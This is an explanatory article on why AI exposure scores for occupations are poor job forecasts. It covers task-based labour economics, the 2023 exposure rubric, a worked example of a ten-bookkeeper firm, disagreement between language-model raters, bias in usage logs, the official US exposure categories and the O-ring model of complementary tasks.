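# Why it is hard to predict which occupations AI will change: task exposure and firm outcomes

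## What an exposure score says and what a job forecast needs

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Economists have built such scores since the 2010s, and the best-known ones now concern large language models, which read and write text and code and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Policymakers, businesses and journalists use the scores to judge which jobs AI will change. A job forecast, by contrast, predicts how many people a company or country will employ in some line of work at a later date. To make a forecast from an exposure score, a forecaster has to add much that the score leaves out, including who will use the AI and whether customers will buy more of the work once it is cheaper.

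Radiology is the usual example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would read scans better than they could within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* revisited the prediction a decade later. By then, US regulators had cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet radiologists were in short supply, partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Reading scans is also only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists check findings against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, communicate the results and sign the reports.

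### Tasks and occupations

A job is the post that one person holds at one firm. A task is one activity within a job, such as reconciling accounts. An occupation is an official category of jobs with similar tasks, such as "Bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks."

Task-by-task analysis of technology owes much to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). In it, Autor, Levy and Murnane treated work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. They concluded that computers could perform the "routine" tasks, which a machine can carry out by following explicit programmed rules. Computers had already taken over calculating and coordinating work from bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators, and had made people who solve problems or handle complex communication more productive. Language models have since widened the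 range of tasks computers can perform, because they can draft a letter without anyone writing out the rules for it, but researchers still analyse technology task by task.

Using US data for 1960 to 1998, Autor and colleagues estimated that shifts in tasks could explain 60% of the rise in relative demand for college-educated workers after 1970. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, which counting the workers in an occupation, such as bookkeeping, would have missed.

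*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) turns the task view into a theory of labour demand. Making a shirt involves tasks such as design, weaving, accounting and sales, and a firm can use people or capital, including software, for each one. When capital takes over a task, workers lose that task (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, which raises demand for labour in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect), as computing did with database design and software development. The net effect on labour demand can be positive or negative. A technology is bad for workers when it is only marginally better than the cheap labour it replaces, because it displaces people without raising productivity enough to create much work elsewhere.

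To apply this to real occupations, researchers need a list of tasks. American studies mostly use O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It covers 1,016 occupational titles, with data for 923, and contains more than 19,000 task statements. For example, O*NET OnLine lists 28 tasks for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. Thirteen are "core" tasks, including matching order forms with invoices, noting discrepancies in records, and general office duties such as filing and answering the telephone. The other fifteen are "supplemental" tasks, including payroll, bank deposits and tax forms.

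These lists don't record how many hours workers spend on each task. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) describes ratings of task statements for importance, relevance and frequency, but a task that a clerk does every day may take only two minutes. Anyone who turns the list into a single number must therefore decide how much each task counts.

### The 2023 rubric

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gave the most influential answer. The title means that generative pre-trained transformers, the type of language model behind ChatGPT, are also general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine. Human raters and, separately, GPT-4 used a rubric to classify O*NET's tasks and activities. The rubric counts a task as exposed if access to a language model would let a worker of average expertise finish it in half the time or less, at equal quality. Equal quality means that the recipient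 would not notice or care that a model had helped.

The main labels are E0 for no exposure, E1 for tasks where a chatbot alone brings the saving, and E2 for tasks where it would take additional software built on top of the model. Three scores follow for each occupation:

- alpha, the share of tasks labelled E1;
- beta, the E1 share plus half the E2 share;
- zeta, the E1 and E2 shares together.

The three exposure scores averaged 14%, 30% and 46% across occupations, based on the human ratings. Core tasks counted twice as much as supplemental ones, which has odd results for individual jobs. For bookkeeping clerks, payroll is a supplemental task with an importance rating of 93 out of 100, higher than all but one of their core tasks. It would still count half as much as matching invoices, a core task rated 78.

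The best-known figures in *GPTs are GPTs* use beta. They put about 80% of US workers in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. The estimates depend heavily on the software that raters had to imagine. Only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but the share rose to 49% when counting all the software that people might build around it. A later version of the paper put these two figures at 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs.

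All of these numbers are now out of date. Raters in 2023 had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year's events. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, found the scores still in use in policy research published as late as 2026. They argue that even fully updated scores would remain "signals, not forecasts", useful for deciding where to look.

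Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", and warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee any change in productivity or automation. In a worked example for raters, they gave an allergist's task of prescribing medication the label E2, which counts towards exposure, while explaining that a person must still use judgement to make the final decision.

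### A firm of ten bookkeepers

At a hypothetical firm, ten bookkeepers all do the same job. It has five tasks that each take the same amount of time: entering transactions, matching invoices, reconciling bank records, preparing payroll and answering clients' questions. AI halves the time the first two take, with no extra software, but doesn't help with the other three.

Two of the five tasks pass the rubric's threshold, so the exposure score is 40%, but the time needed to keep one client's books falls by only 20%. Before AI, each task took 20% of that time. Now two tasks take 10% each and the other three still take 20% each, which adds up to 80% of the old total.

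The exposure score is 40% but the time saving is only 20% because the score's threshold tests whether AI saves at least half the time on a task, not how much it saves. If AI did the two tasks entirely by itself, the score would still be 40%, but time per unit would fall by 40%. If AI instead cut the time for each of the five tasks by 40%, time per unit would also fall by 40%, but the score would be zero. When tasks take different amounts of time, the same score can correspond to an even wider range of savings. If entering transactions and matching invoices together took up only a tenth of the week, halving the time they take would save 5% of the total, but a score that counts tasks equally would still be 40%.

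Suppose, though, that the 20% is exactly right. It still does not give the number of bookkeepers, which depends on how much bookkeeping the firm does:

bookkeepers needed = 10 × 0.8 × (new volume of work ÷ old volume of work)

If the amount of work stays the same, the firm needs eight people. With 25% more work it needs ten, and with 50% more it needs twelve. The exposure score and the time saving are the same in all three cases. The formula also assumes that all ten bookkeepers use the AI, that their job otherwise stays the same, and that the firm adjusts its staff to its workload. Any of these assumptions could be wrong.

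### From the task to the headcount

At least six steps separate a task's exposure score from a change in employment: capability, adoption, the reorganisation of the job, cost and price, demand, and hiring. The effect on employment can grow, shrink or change direction at each step.

A job forecast first needs an estimate of what AI can do, and exposure scores are an uncertain measure of that. Each rating is a judgement based on a one-line description of a task. Eloundou and colleagues guessed that real time savings would fall short of their estimates, and set a high threshold for exposure partly for that reason. But older ratings may also understate what AI can do now, since it may be able to finish alone some tasks that it could only speed up in 2023. Raters also disagree. Lund and colleagues report that three AI models from 2026 applied the same rubric and produced average scores that differed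 by a factor of 3.6.

A job forecast also depends on adoption, which is a firm's or worker's actual use of AI, as distinct from what AI could do. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) criticise the prevailing scores for ignoring the economic, legal, ethical and social conditions that govern adoption. In the 2023 ratings, people and GPT-4 tended to have difficulty rating tasks where AI could help only if several people changed their habits, such as negotiations, and tasks where a rule or norm calls for human oversight. If only five of the ten bookkeepers use the AI, the old volume of work needs 8.75 people instead of eight. Jobs at a firm that never adopts AI aren't necessarily safe either, because the firm may lose clients to one that does.

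The effect of freeing a fifth of the week depends on how the firm reorganises the job. It might give the remaining tasks to eight people and close two posts. It might have the bookkeepers spend the time checking the AI's entries, which would reduce the saving. Or it might keep all ten bookkeepers and add a sixth task, such as advising on cash flow, which would make theirs a different job. *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' official outlook for the occupation, predicts that the same amount of work will need fewer employees and that those who remain will take on a more analytical and advisory role.

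If wages were the firm's only expense and the AI were free, the cost of keeping a client's books would fall by 20%. A software subscription worth 5% of the old cost would reduce that saving to 15%. The firm can pass the saving on to clients as a lower price or keep it as profit, but only a lower price or a better service gives clients a reason to buy more. Pass-through is the share of a cost reduction that reaches customers as a lower price.

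Most bookkeepers do not work for firms that sell bookkeeping. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 14% of them in professional, scientific and technical services, the group that includes accounting and payroll firms. The rest work for builders, shops, wholesalers, clinics and other employers that need bookkeeping to support their main work. A builder doesn't sell bookkeeping, so it has no bookkeeping price to cut. When bookkeeping becomes cheaper, the builder may want more frequent accounts, or it may keep the savings.

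In the example, the volume of work must grow by 25% to offset the time saved. Whether a lower price would bring in that much work depends on how strongly buyers respond to price (the price elasticity of demand). Employment at a firm can also move differently from employment in the occupation. If the ten-person firm cuts its price and wins clients from a slower competitor, its headcount may hold or rise while the total number of bookkeepers falls.

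Finally, the firm decides what to do about staff, and it can reduce their number without dismissing anyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 144,100 openings a year for bookkeeping clerks over the coming decade, all of them to replace people who leave the occupation or stop working. That is a little over 9% of the 1,532,400 jobs in 2025. At that rate, a firm with ten bookkeepers loses about one a year and could go down to eight in roughly two years by not filling vacancies. The loss would then fall on applicants who were never hired, and it would not show up in a study of layoffs. The firm could also cut hours, hold down pay, or replace two junior clerks with one experienced one. Changes in hours, pay, staff experience, headcount, hiring and output are all firm-level outcomes, and they do not have to move together.

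The Bureau projects that employment in the occupation as a whole will fall 6%, or by 85,600 jobs, between 2025 and 2035. That projection may turn out wrong, but it is a forecast because it gives a date and a number of jobs, which no exposure score does.

### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

To measure the effect of AI on employment, a researcher needs to know what employment would have been without it. Autor and colleagues described the ideal experiment for computers as a comparison of two identical, isolated economies, where the price of computing collapses in only one. Researchers cannot run this experiment for AI, so they use three substitutes.

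Many studies compare occupations with high and low exposure scores, before and after language models became widely available. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect of something that reached only one group, or reached it much more than the other, by comparing how the two groups changed over time. If employment fell by 6% in highly exposed occupations and by 2% in the rest, the estimated effect is a fall of 4 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if employment in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* notes that it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other economic shocks. For example, the economists who wrote a widely discussed paper on early-career workers now accept that the declines before 2024 probably had macroeconomic causes.

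Other studies compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, often again using difference-in-differences. These studies observe AI use directly, while occupation studies infer it from a score. But firms choose whether to adopt, and a company that is already growing may buy AI and hire staff for the same reason. Researchers can address this problem with an instrument, which is an outside cause that makes some firms more likely to adopt AI and affects their employment only through adoption. Suppose the maker of one accounting package adds an AI assistant a year before its rival does, for purely technical reasons. Firms that had long used the first package would then adopt AI earlier for reasons unrelated to staffing, and a researcher could attribute the resulting difference in headcount to AI. That conclusion would not hold if the two packages already attracted different kinds of firm,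 for example if fast-growing firms tended to choose the first. Even a valid instrument estimates the effect only for firms whose adoption it changed, and not for those that would have bought AI anyway or refused it regardless.

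## How exposure scores are built and why they disagree

Researchers who compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI must choose how to score exposure. Existing scores are based on opinions about tasks, opinions about human abilities, the text of patents, or records of what people use AI for. The choice of score affects which occupations count as exposed, and sometimes whether AI appears to have reduced employment.

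### Ratings, abilities, patents and usage records

Many scores follow the 2023 rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, which counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes. Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, apply the same rubric. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) uses a lower threshold, a 25% time saving, and draws on British surveys in which workers report how important each task is in their jobs. Two British bookkeepers with different duties can therefore get different scores, while the American scores are the same for everyone in an occupation.

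Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) started from abilities instead of tasks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics guide *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026). Survey respondents judged whether ten AI applications, such as image recognition, were related to the abilities people need at work. They did not judge whether AI could do any particular piece of work faster. An occupation scores highly if it depends on abilities that respondents linked to AI.

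Webb (2020) looked for overlap between the text of AI patents and O*NET's task descriptions. If many AI patents describe diagnosing disease, for example, an occupation that diagnoses disease gets a high score. This replaces raters' opinions with a record of what inventors were trying to build. But some inventions never work or never reach the market, and Webb's patents predate ChatGPT.

AI companies can also see what people use their products for. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a measure called observed exposure. Software matches each Claude conversation to the O*NET task that it most resembles. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write the score for each task as a product of three terms:

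task coverage = (1 if the data show at least 100 work-related uses, otherwise 0) × (1 if the 2023 rating is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × automation factor

The automation factor is 1 if people hand the whole task to Claude and 0.5 if they only use Claude for help, with mixtures in between. Suppose people regularly have Claude enter transactions from start to finish, but the data contain only 60 cases of matching invoices, too few to count. At the firm of ten bookkeepers, where each of the five tasks takes a fifth of the time, observed exposure would be 20%, compared with 40% under the 2023 rubric. If people only asked Claude for help with entering transactions, observed exposure would be 10%.

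Microsoft researchers built a similar measure from conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. Theirs also accounts for how often the AI succeeded and whether it did at least a moderate part of the activity.

### From task ratings to an occupation's score

Most of these methods produce a rating for each task, and a weighted average turns the ratings into one number for the occupation:

exposure score = sum of (task weight × task rating) ÷ sum of task weights

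Researchers disagree about how to weight tasks. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks double weight. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used O*NET's importance ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate how much time each task takes, while Mouchel and colleagues estimated time from workers' answers about how often they do each task.

They also have to decide how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with additional software. Suppose that raters put payroll, the fourth task at the bookkeeping firm, in this group. Suppose also that payroll is the only supplemental task, and that the five tasks take 5%, 5%, 30%, 20% and 40% of the week. The same ratings then produce scores ranging from 10% to 60%:

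| Task weights | No credit for payroll | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equal | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Core tasks count double | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| Share of working time | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Time weights matter most in this example. They lower the exposure score because the two tasks that AI can already speed up take little of the week, but they would raise the score of an occupation whose exposed tasks fill most of the day.

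### The official US categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published AI exposure categories alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. It combined five existing scores to rate the exposure of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. Three of the scores, by Felten, Eloundou, Eisfeldt and their co-authors, estimate what AI could do. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, use records of what people do with it.

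The Bureau first converted every score to a percentile rank, so that an occupation at 0.8 scores higher than 80% of the others. It predicted missing ranks for 75 occupations from their other scores and their broad occupational group. It then took the median of each occupation's three theoretical ranks and the median of its two usage ranks, and used a clustering algorithm to group occupations with similar pairs of medians.

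Percentile ranks allow scores on different scales to be combined, but they discard the overall level of exposure. If AI became able to do twice as much in every occupation, every rank would stay the same. "Very high" therefore means more exposed than other occupations, and a "low" occupation could still have many tasks that AI can do. The five scores also overlap, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent measurements. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the framework of Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic's measure gives no credit for any task that the 2023 ratings ruled out.

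The Bureau warns that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages or productivity, or an estimate of how likely anyone is to adopt AI. The three theoretical scores also assume that AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

### One rubric, four raters

Language models now do much of the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested whether the choice of model matters. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the 2023 rubric and identical tasks, then compared the results with GPT-4's original ratings. The newer models agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6.

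Accounts of the study differ on what its most-quoted figures measure. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives 14% to 51% as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect, and 3% to 51% as the share of occupations at high risk. Yin's own opinion piece, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. The Northwestern version is almost certainly right, because the study's abstract reports that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and 51 divided by 14 is 3.6. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also report the range as average exposure.

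The differences for single occupations can be even larger. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 rated them just over 50%, and Claude rated them 80%. Claude also rated managers, from chief executives to factory supervisors, as highly exposed, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. Lund and colleagues report that the models disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that mix mental and physical work. A one-line description such as "supervise staff" can cover both drawing up a rota and settling a quarrel, so raters may be scoring different tasks.

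Yin and colleagues then used each set of ratings in a difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect on employment. In data on individual workers, the estimate varied 2.4-fold depending on which model had produced the ratings. In county data, it ranged from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant. The Financial Times attributes the negative estimate to GPT-4's ratings and the positive one to Gemini's. The positive estimate is poor evidence that AI created jobs, since chance could easily have produced it. But the choice of model could still determine whether a researcher concluded that AI reduced employment or found no clear effect.

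Some of the disagreement may reflect progress in AI. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 had information about abilities that AI lacked when GPT-4 rated the jobs, and on average GPT-5 rated jobs about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had. Progress cannot explain why Gemini, also a newer model, gave such low scores.

A different rubric produced much closer agreement. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had three 2026 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, rate how easily AI could learn each of 17,951 tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets feedback on the results. Tasks that need a human body scored zero. The models rated every other task from 1 to 10 on eight questions, including whether someone can check the result and whether a computer can simulate the work setting. When averaged by occupation, the main model's scores correlated at 0.971 and 0.965 with those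 of the other two, where 1 is the maximum. The three models' overall average scores were also close, at 29, 29 and 33 out of 100.

Narrower questions probably helped, and averaging eight answers cancels out some of the noise. Some of the agreement was also easy to reach, because about 44% of tasks scored zero for being physical, and models rarely disagree about whether a task such as washing dishes is physical. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the newer models. When Mouchel and colleagues gave seven other models an updated version of the 2023 rubric, together with evidence about each task, the models' average ratings still ranged from about 0.21 to 0.37. That spread is smaller than the one Yin and colleagues found, but it is still large for a number that policymakers might treat as a fact about an occupation.

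Even perfect agreement would not prove the ratings correct, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Yin and colleagues call the approach circular because it uses AI to measure exposure to AI.

### Exposure and cognitive work

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, concludes that two exposure scores largely relabel cognitive work, a problem that remains even if every rater agrees. He compared scores for 773 occupations with indices of how much cognitive and manual ability each occupation needs. The Felten score had a correlation of 0.85 with cognitive ability and −0.91 with manual ability. GPT-4's ratings under the 2023 rubric had correlations of 0.70 and −0.83.

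Workers in exposed occupations earn more on average, but Rai found that among occupations with similar cognitive content, a higher score on either measure went with lower pay. Wages in exposed occupations also seemed to diverge before ChatGPT's release, but this divergence nearly disappeared once he accounted for cognitive content.

Language models work with language, so a valid exposure score should be higher for paralegals than for roofers. But this strong link with cognitive work makes it hard to use the score to isolate the effect of AI, because anything else that happened to office jobs after 2022 will look like an effect of AI too. For example, the Financial Times describes a study that found the rise of remote work may account for the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does.

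Rai advises researchers to control for cognitive content by comparing occupations that need similar levels of it. This helps, but it leaves little variation in the Felten score to study. The score has a correlation of 0.85 with cognitive ability, which therefore accounts for about 72% of its variation. The remaining 28% includes any errors in the score.

Webb's patent score doesn't have this problem. Its correlation with cognitive content was only 0.13, and its link with wages did not reverse. But it was nearly unrelated to the other two scores, with correlations of 0.03 and −0.03. The patent score may capture something real about AI that raters miss, or little about language models. Rai points out that nobody in his comparison tested its validity either.

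### Possible use and observed use

Records of what people do with AI show far less exposure than estimates of what they could do with it. In computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory put theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, were in occupations with no observed exposure.

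The gap has several causes. AI may not do a task well enough, the law may require a person to do it, or a firm may lack the right software or need someone to check the output. For example, the 2023 ratings count authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Part of the gap also comes from how they calculate observed exposure. If everyone in an occupation used Claude to help with every task but never handed one over completely, observed exposure would be only 50%.

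The data also cover only Anthropic's products, so they miss a lawyer who relies on a specialised legal service. A score of zero can mean that nobody uses AI for a task, that people use another product for it, or that they use Claude for it fewer than 100 times. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match had a score above zero.

Observed exposure also depends on the 2023 ratings, because a task that those ratings ruled out scores zero however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, therefore does not treat a hybrid score of this kind as independent evidence of adoption. The restriction excludes little, as tasks rated unexposed account for only 3% of observed Claude usage. But it favors GPT-4 over newer models when raters are judged against this score, because only the newer models can have ruled out a task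 that counts as used.

Massenkoff and McCrory applied their measure to US survey data and found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but they did find tentative signs of slower hiring of young people.

### Whose conversations the logs contain

Some occupations are overrepresented among Claude users and others are underrepresented. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measured this by dividing an occupation's share of a platform's conversations by its share of employment. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer Claude conversations, a ratio of about 9. Their share of conversations is 52% among businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations, a ratio of about 0.08.

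To see whether the choice of score matters, Yin and Ogut ran the same difference-in-differences regression with ten different usage-based exposure scores, drawn from various Claude data releases or from Microsoft Copilot. They used US census survey data for 2015 to 2024, with 13.1 million yearly records of individual workers. All ten estimates of the effect on employment were negative, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. The date of the data alone made a large difference. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest release of consumer Claude data, and 0.22 percentage points using the latest.

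Five of the scores cover only about two thirds of the sample, so some of the spread across the ten runs may come from which workers those scores leave out.

In a separate test, Yin and Ogut kept the company and the rubric the same but replaced consumer conversations with business ones. The estimated effect changed from negative and significant to positive and insignificant in each of the three data releases that allowed the comparison. They attribute this to the two groups of users having different occupations. The groups may also use Claude for different tasks, since business traffic consists of requests that software sends automatically, not ones that an employee types into a chat window.

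Yin and Ogut then divided each occupation's score by its ratio to correct for over-representation. This shrank the estimated employment effect by 93% for Anthropic's measure, leaving it statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, the effect shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant. The correction also changed the most exposed occupations from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

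That correction may go too far because it assumes that an occupation with ten times as many users gets a score about ten times too high. But in Anthropic's published measure, a task counts as covered once it passes 100 uses, and further conversations don't change that. Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as two ends of a range in which the true effect may lie, which seems more reasonable.

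Matching conversations to tasks causes another distortion. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher, cited by Yin and Ogut, compared chat records with a survey of workers. The matching software assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list it. In the chat data, the top 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of AI use, compared with 19% in the survey.

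Usage logs also record only people who work with AI, and more data would not remove this limit. If a firm replaces a bookkeeper with software from another supplier, the bookkeeper stops adding conversations to the logs, and the occupation may look less exposed. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data are better at showing where AI helps its current users than where it replaces workers.

### Updating the 2023 ratings

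AI has improved a great deal since Eloundou and colleagues did their work. Lund and colleagues find that the best models in 2026 score about 26% higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The index has no fixed relationship to work, so this does not mean AI can do 26% more tasks. The change in what raters are told to imagine is easier to interpret. In 2023 it was a chatbot with a 2,000-word limit. The rubric that Mouchel and colleagues wrote in 2026 describes an assistant that can plan, browse the web, and operate ordinary office programs through a worker's own account.

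Their index is meant to replace the 2023 ratings with ones that other researchers can inspect and rerun. Seven models with freely available weights rated 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. In one version, each model was given recent news and research about the task, along with information about working conditions. It then had to break the task into steps and identify the one that takes up most of the time. In another version, it was given only the task and the rubric. For both versions, the researchers tried a simple average of the seven ratings and a weighted average calibrated to Claude usage.

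With the added context, six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had in 2023, as one would expect after three years of progress. But they were much less willing to say that AI could speed up a task with additional software or image recognition. GPT-4 had put 41.4% of tasks in this group, and the newer models put only 12% to 24% there. Whether exposure appears to have risen or fallen since 2023 therefore depends on how much such tasks count. The table shows the number of US workers in occupations with scores above 0.5:

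| Credit for tasks that need additional software or image recognition | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 2026 index, simple average | 2026 index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues call the amount of credit a normative choice that no data can settle. That is true of a score for today, but as developers build some of the missing software, researchers will be able to see which of these tasks it speeds up.

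The context made a comparable difference. Without it, the simple average put 69.0 million workers above 0.5 instead of 39.0 million. Some individual occupations moved even more between the 2023 ratings and the calibrated index, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86.

Calibration has its own drawbacks. Under Anthropic's rule, 92% of tasks show no Claude usage, so the fitting procedure favours whichever model gives the lowest ratings. It gave one such model just over half the total weight. Calibration also shifts exposure towards the occupations of Claude's users. Mouchel and colleagues therefore released both versions.

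The index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink instead accounts for progress by rating what AI could learn. Power plant operators and railway conductors score high on it and low on the 2023 ratings, because their monitoring work involves little text but has results that a computer can check. Musicians and chief executives score low on it and high on the 2023 ratings. The index may help anticipate the next improvements in AI, but it relies on a prediction about which training methods will matter.

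### Scores as maps

Defenders of exposure scores say the scores are meant to show where to look for change, not how much will happen. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) took this view when the federal categories came out. In *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, the agency's director described them as another tool for understanding where tasks may change, to combine with the state's own employment data. Despite her criticisms, Yin still thinks the scores are useful indicators of where AI is advancing fastest.

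Usage data support a modest version of this defence. Tasks that the 2023 ratings count as fully exposed make up only about 13.5% of all tasks but account for 68% of observed Claude usage. The ratings therefore predicted where much of the use would fall, but they were much worse at finer distinctions. Mouchel and colleagues took the tasks that GPT-4 had rated at least partly exposed and checked whether its ratings were higher for those with recorded Claude usage. The ratings scored 0.543, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own versions of the ratings scored 0.64 to 0.67, which still leaves many mistakes.

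Errors in exposure scores can misdirect money. Yin and Ogut considered a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund for the most exposed occupations. If officials ranked occupations by platform usage, 39% of the money would go to occupations that would not count as exposed after adjusting the ranking to the workforce.

The easiest remedy is to repeat an analysis with several raters and publish the full range of results, as Yin and colleagues recommend. If the estimated effect on employment is similar whichever model rates the tasks, the choice of rater probably doesn't explain it. Researchers who use platform data can likewise compare several platforms, and can report results with and without adjusting the data to match the workforce. Lund and colleagues describe work by Frank and colleagues, who combined several older scores and found that the combination tracked unemployment risk better than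 any single score.

Open indices make such checks easier. Mouchel and colleagues stored every rating, so anyone can change the credit for additional software without rerunning the models. Their system re-rates a task only when the most relevant news and research about it changes, and it keeps each dated release for comparison.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that all five of its sources treat an occupation as a bundle of independent tasks, abilities or activities, and ignore bottlenecks and complementarities between them. More raters and fresher data would not remove this assumption. For the ten bookkeepers, it means assuming that faster transaction entry has no effect on the value of reconciling the bank records or answering clients' questions.

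## When automating one task raises the value of the others

Adding up task ratings gives the effect on a whole job only if the tasks are independent (economists say "separable"), which is doubtful in bookkeeping. Reconciling bank records is worth little if the transactions behind them are wrong, and a clerk who no longer enters transactions has more time to find out why an account doesn't balance. Such tasks are complements, meaning that doing one better or with less effort makes another worth more.

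### The O-ring production function

The standard model of complementary tasks comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The O-rings were seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because that one malfunctioned. Kremer described a product that takes n tasks to make. Each task has a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that it can be expected to keep after a worker has done that task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Leaving out capital, such as machines and buildings, expected output is

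output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker if everyone does everything perfectly.

Because the qualities multiply, small errors build up. A product that goes through five tasks, each done at a quality of 0.95, keeps 77% of its full value, while at 0.99 it keeps 95%. The value of improving one task also depends on the quality of the others. Raising one of the five from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 10% of full value if the other four are perfect, but only about 4% if they are also at 0.8. Kremer also assumed that a firm cannot make up for poor quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

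Kremer wanted to explain why wages and productivity differ, especially between rich and poor countries. In 2015, Autor applied Kremer's idea to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps of a process cheaper, faster or more reliable, the steps people still do become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the passage.

### Ten hours and five tasks

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) adapt Kremer's model to a single worker's job. They make the quality of a task depend on how much time the worker spends on it, rather than on the worker's skill. When a machine takes over a task at a given quality, the worker spreads the same total time over fewer tasks, which they call the "focus" mechanism.

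Imas and Shukla, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, set out the simplest case, in which all n tasks are alike. The worker has h hours, and each hour spent on a task adds a units of quality to it. Dividing the time equally is best, so each task has quality ah/n and output is

output before = (ah/n)ⁿ

Now the firm automates k of the tasks at quality θ (the Greek letter theta). The worker divides the h hours among the other n − k tasks:

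output after = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Output rises if the second expression is larger than the first. Moving everything except θᵏ to the other side gives

θᵏ > (ah/n)ᵏ × ((n − k)/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and taking the k-th root gives the break-even quality:

θ > (ah/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The first factor, ah/n, is the quality the worker achieved before automation. The second is less than 1 as long as some tasks remain manual, so a machine can do a task worse than the worker did and still raise output.

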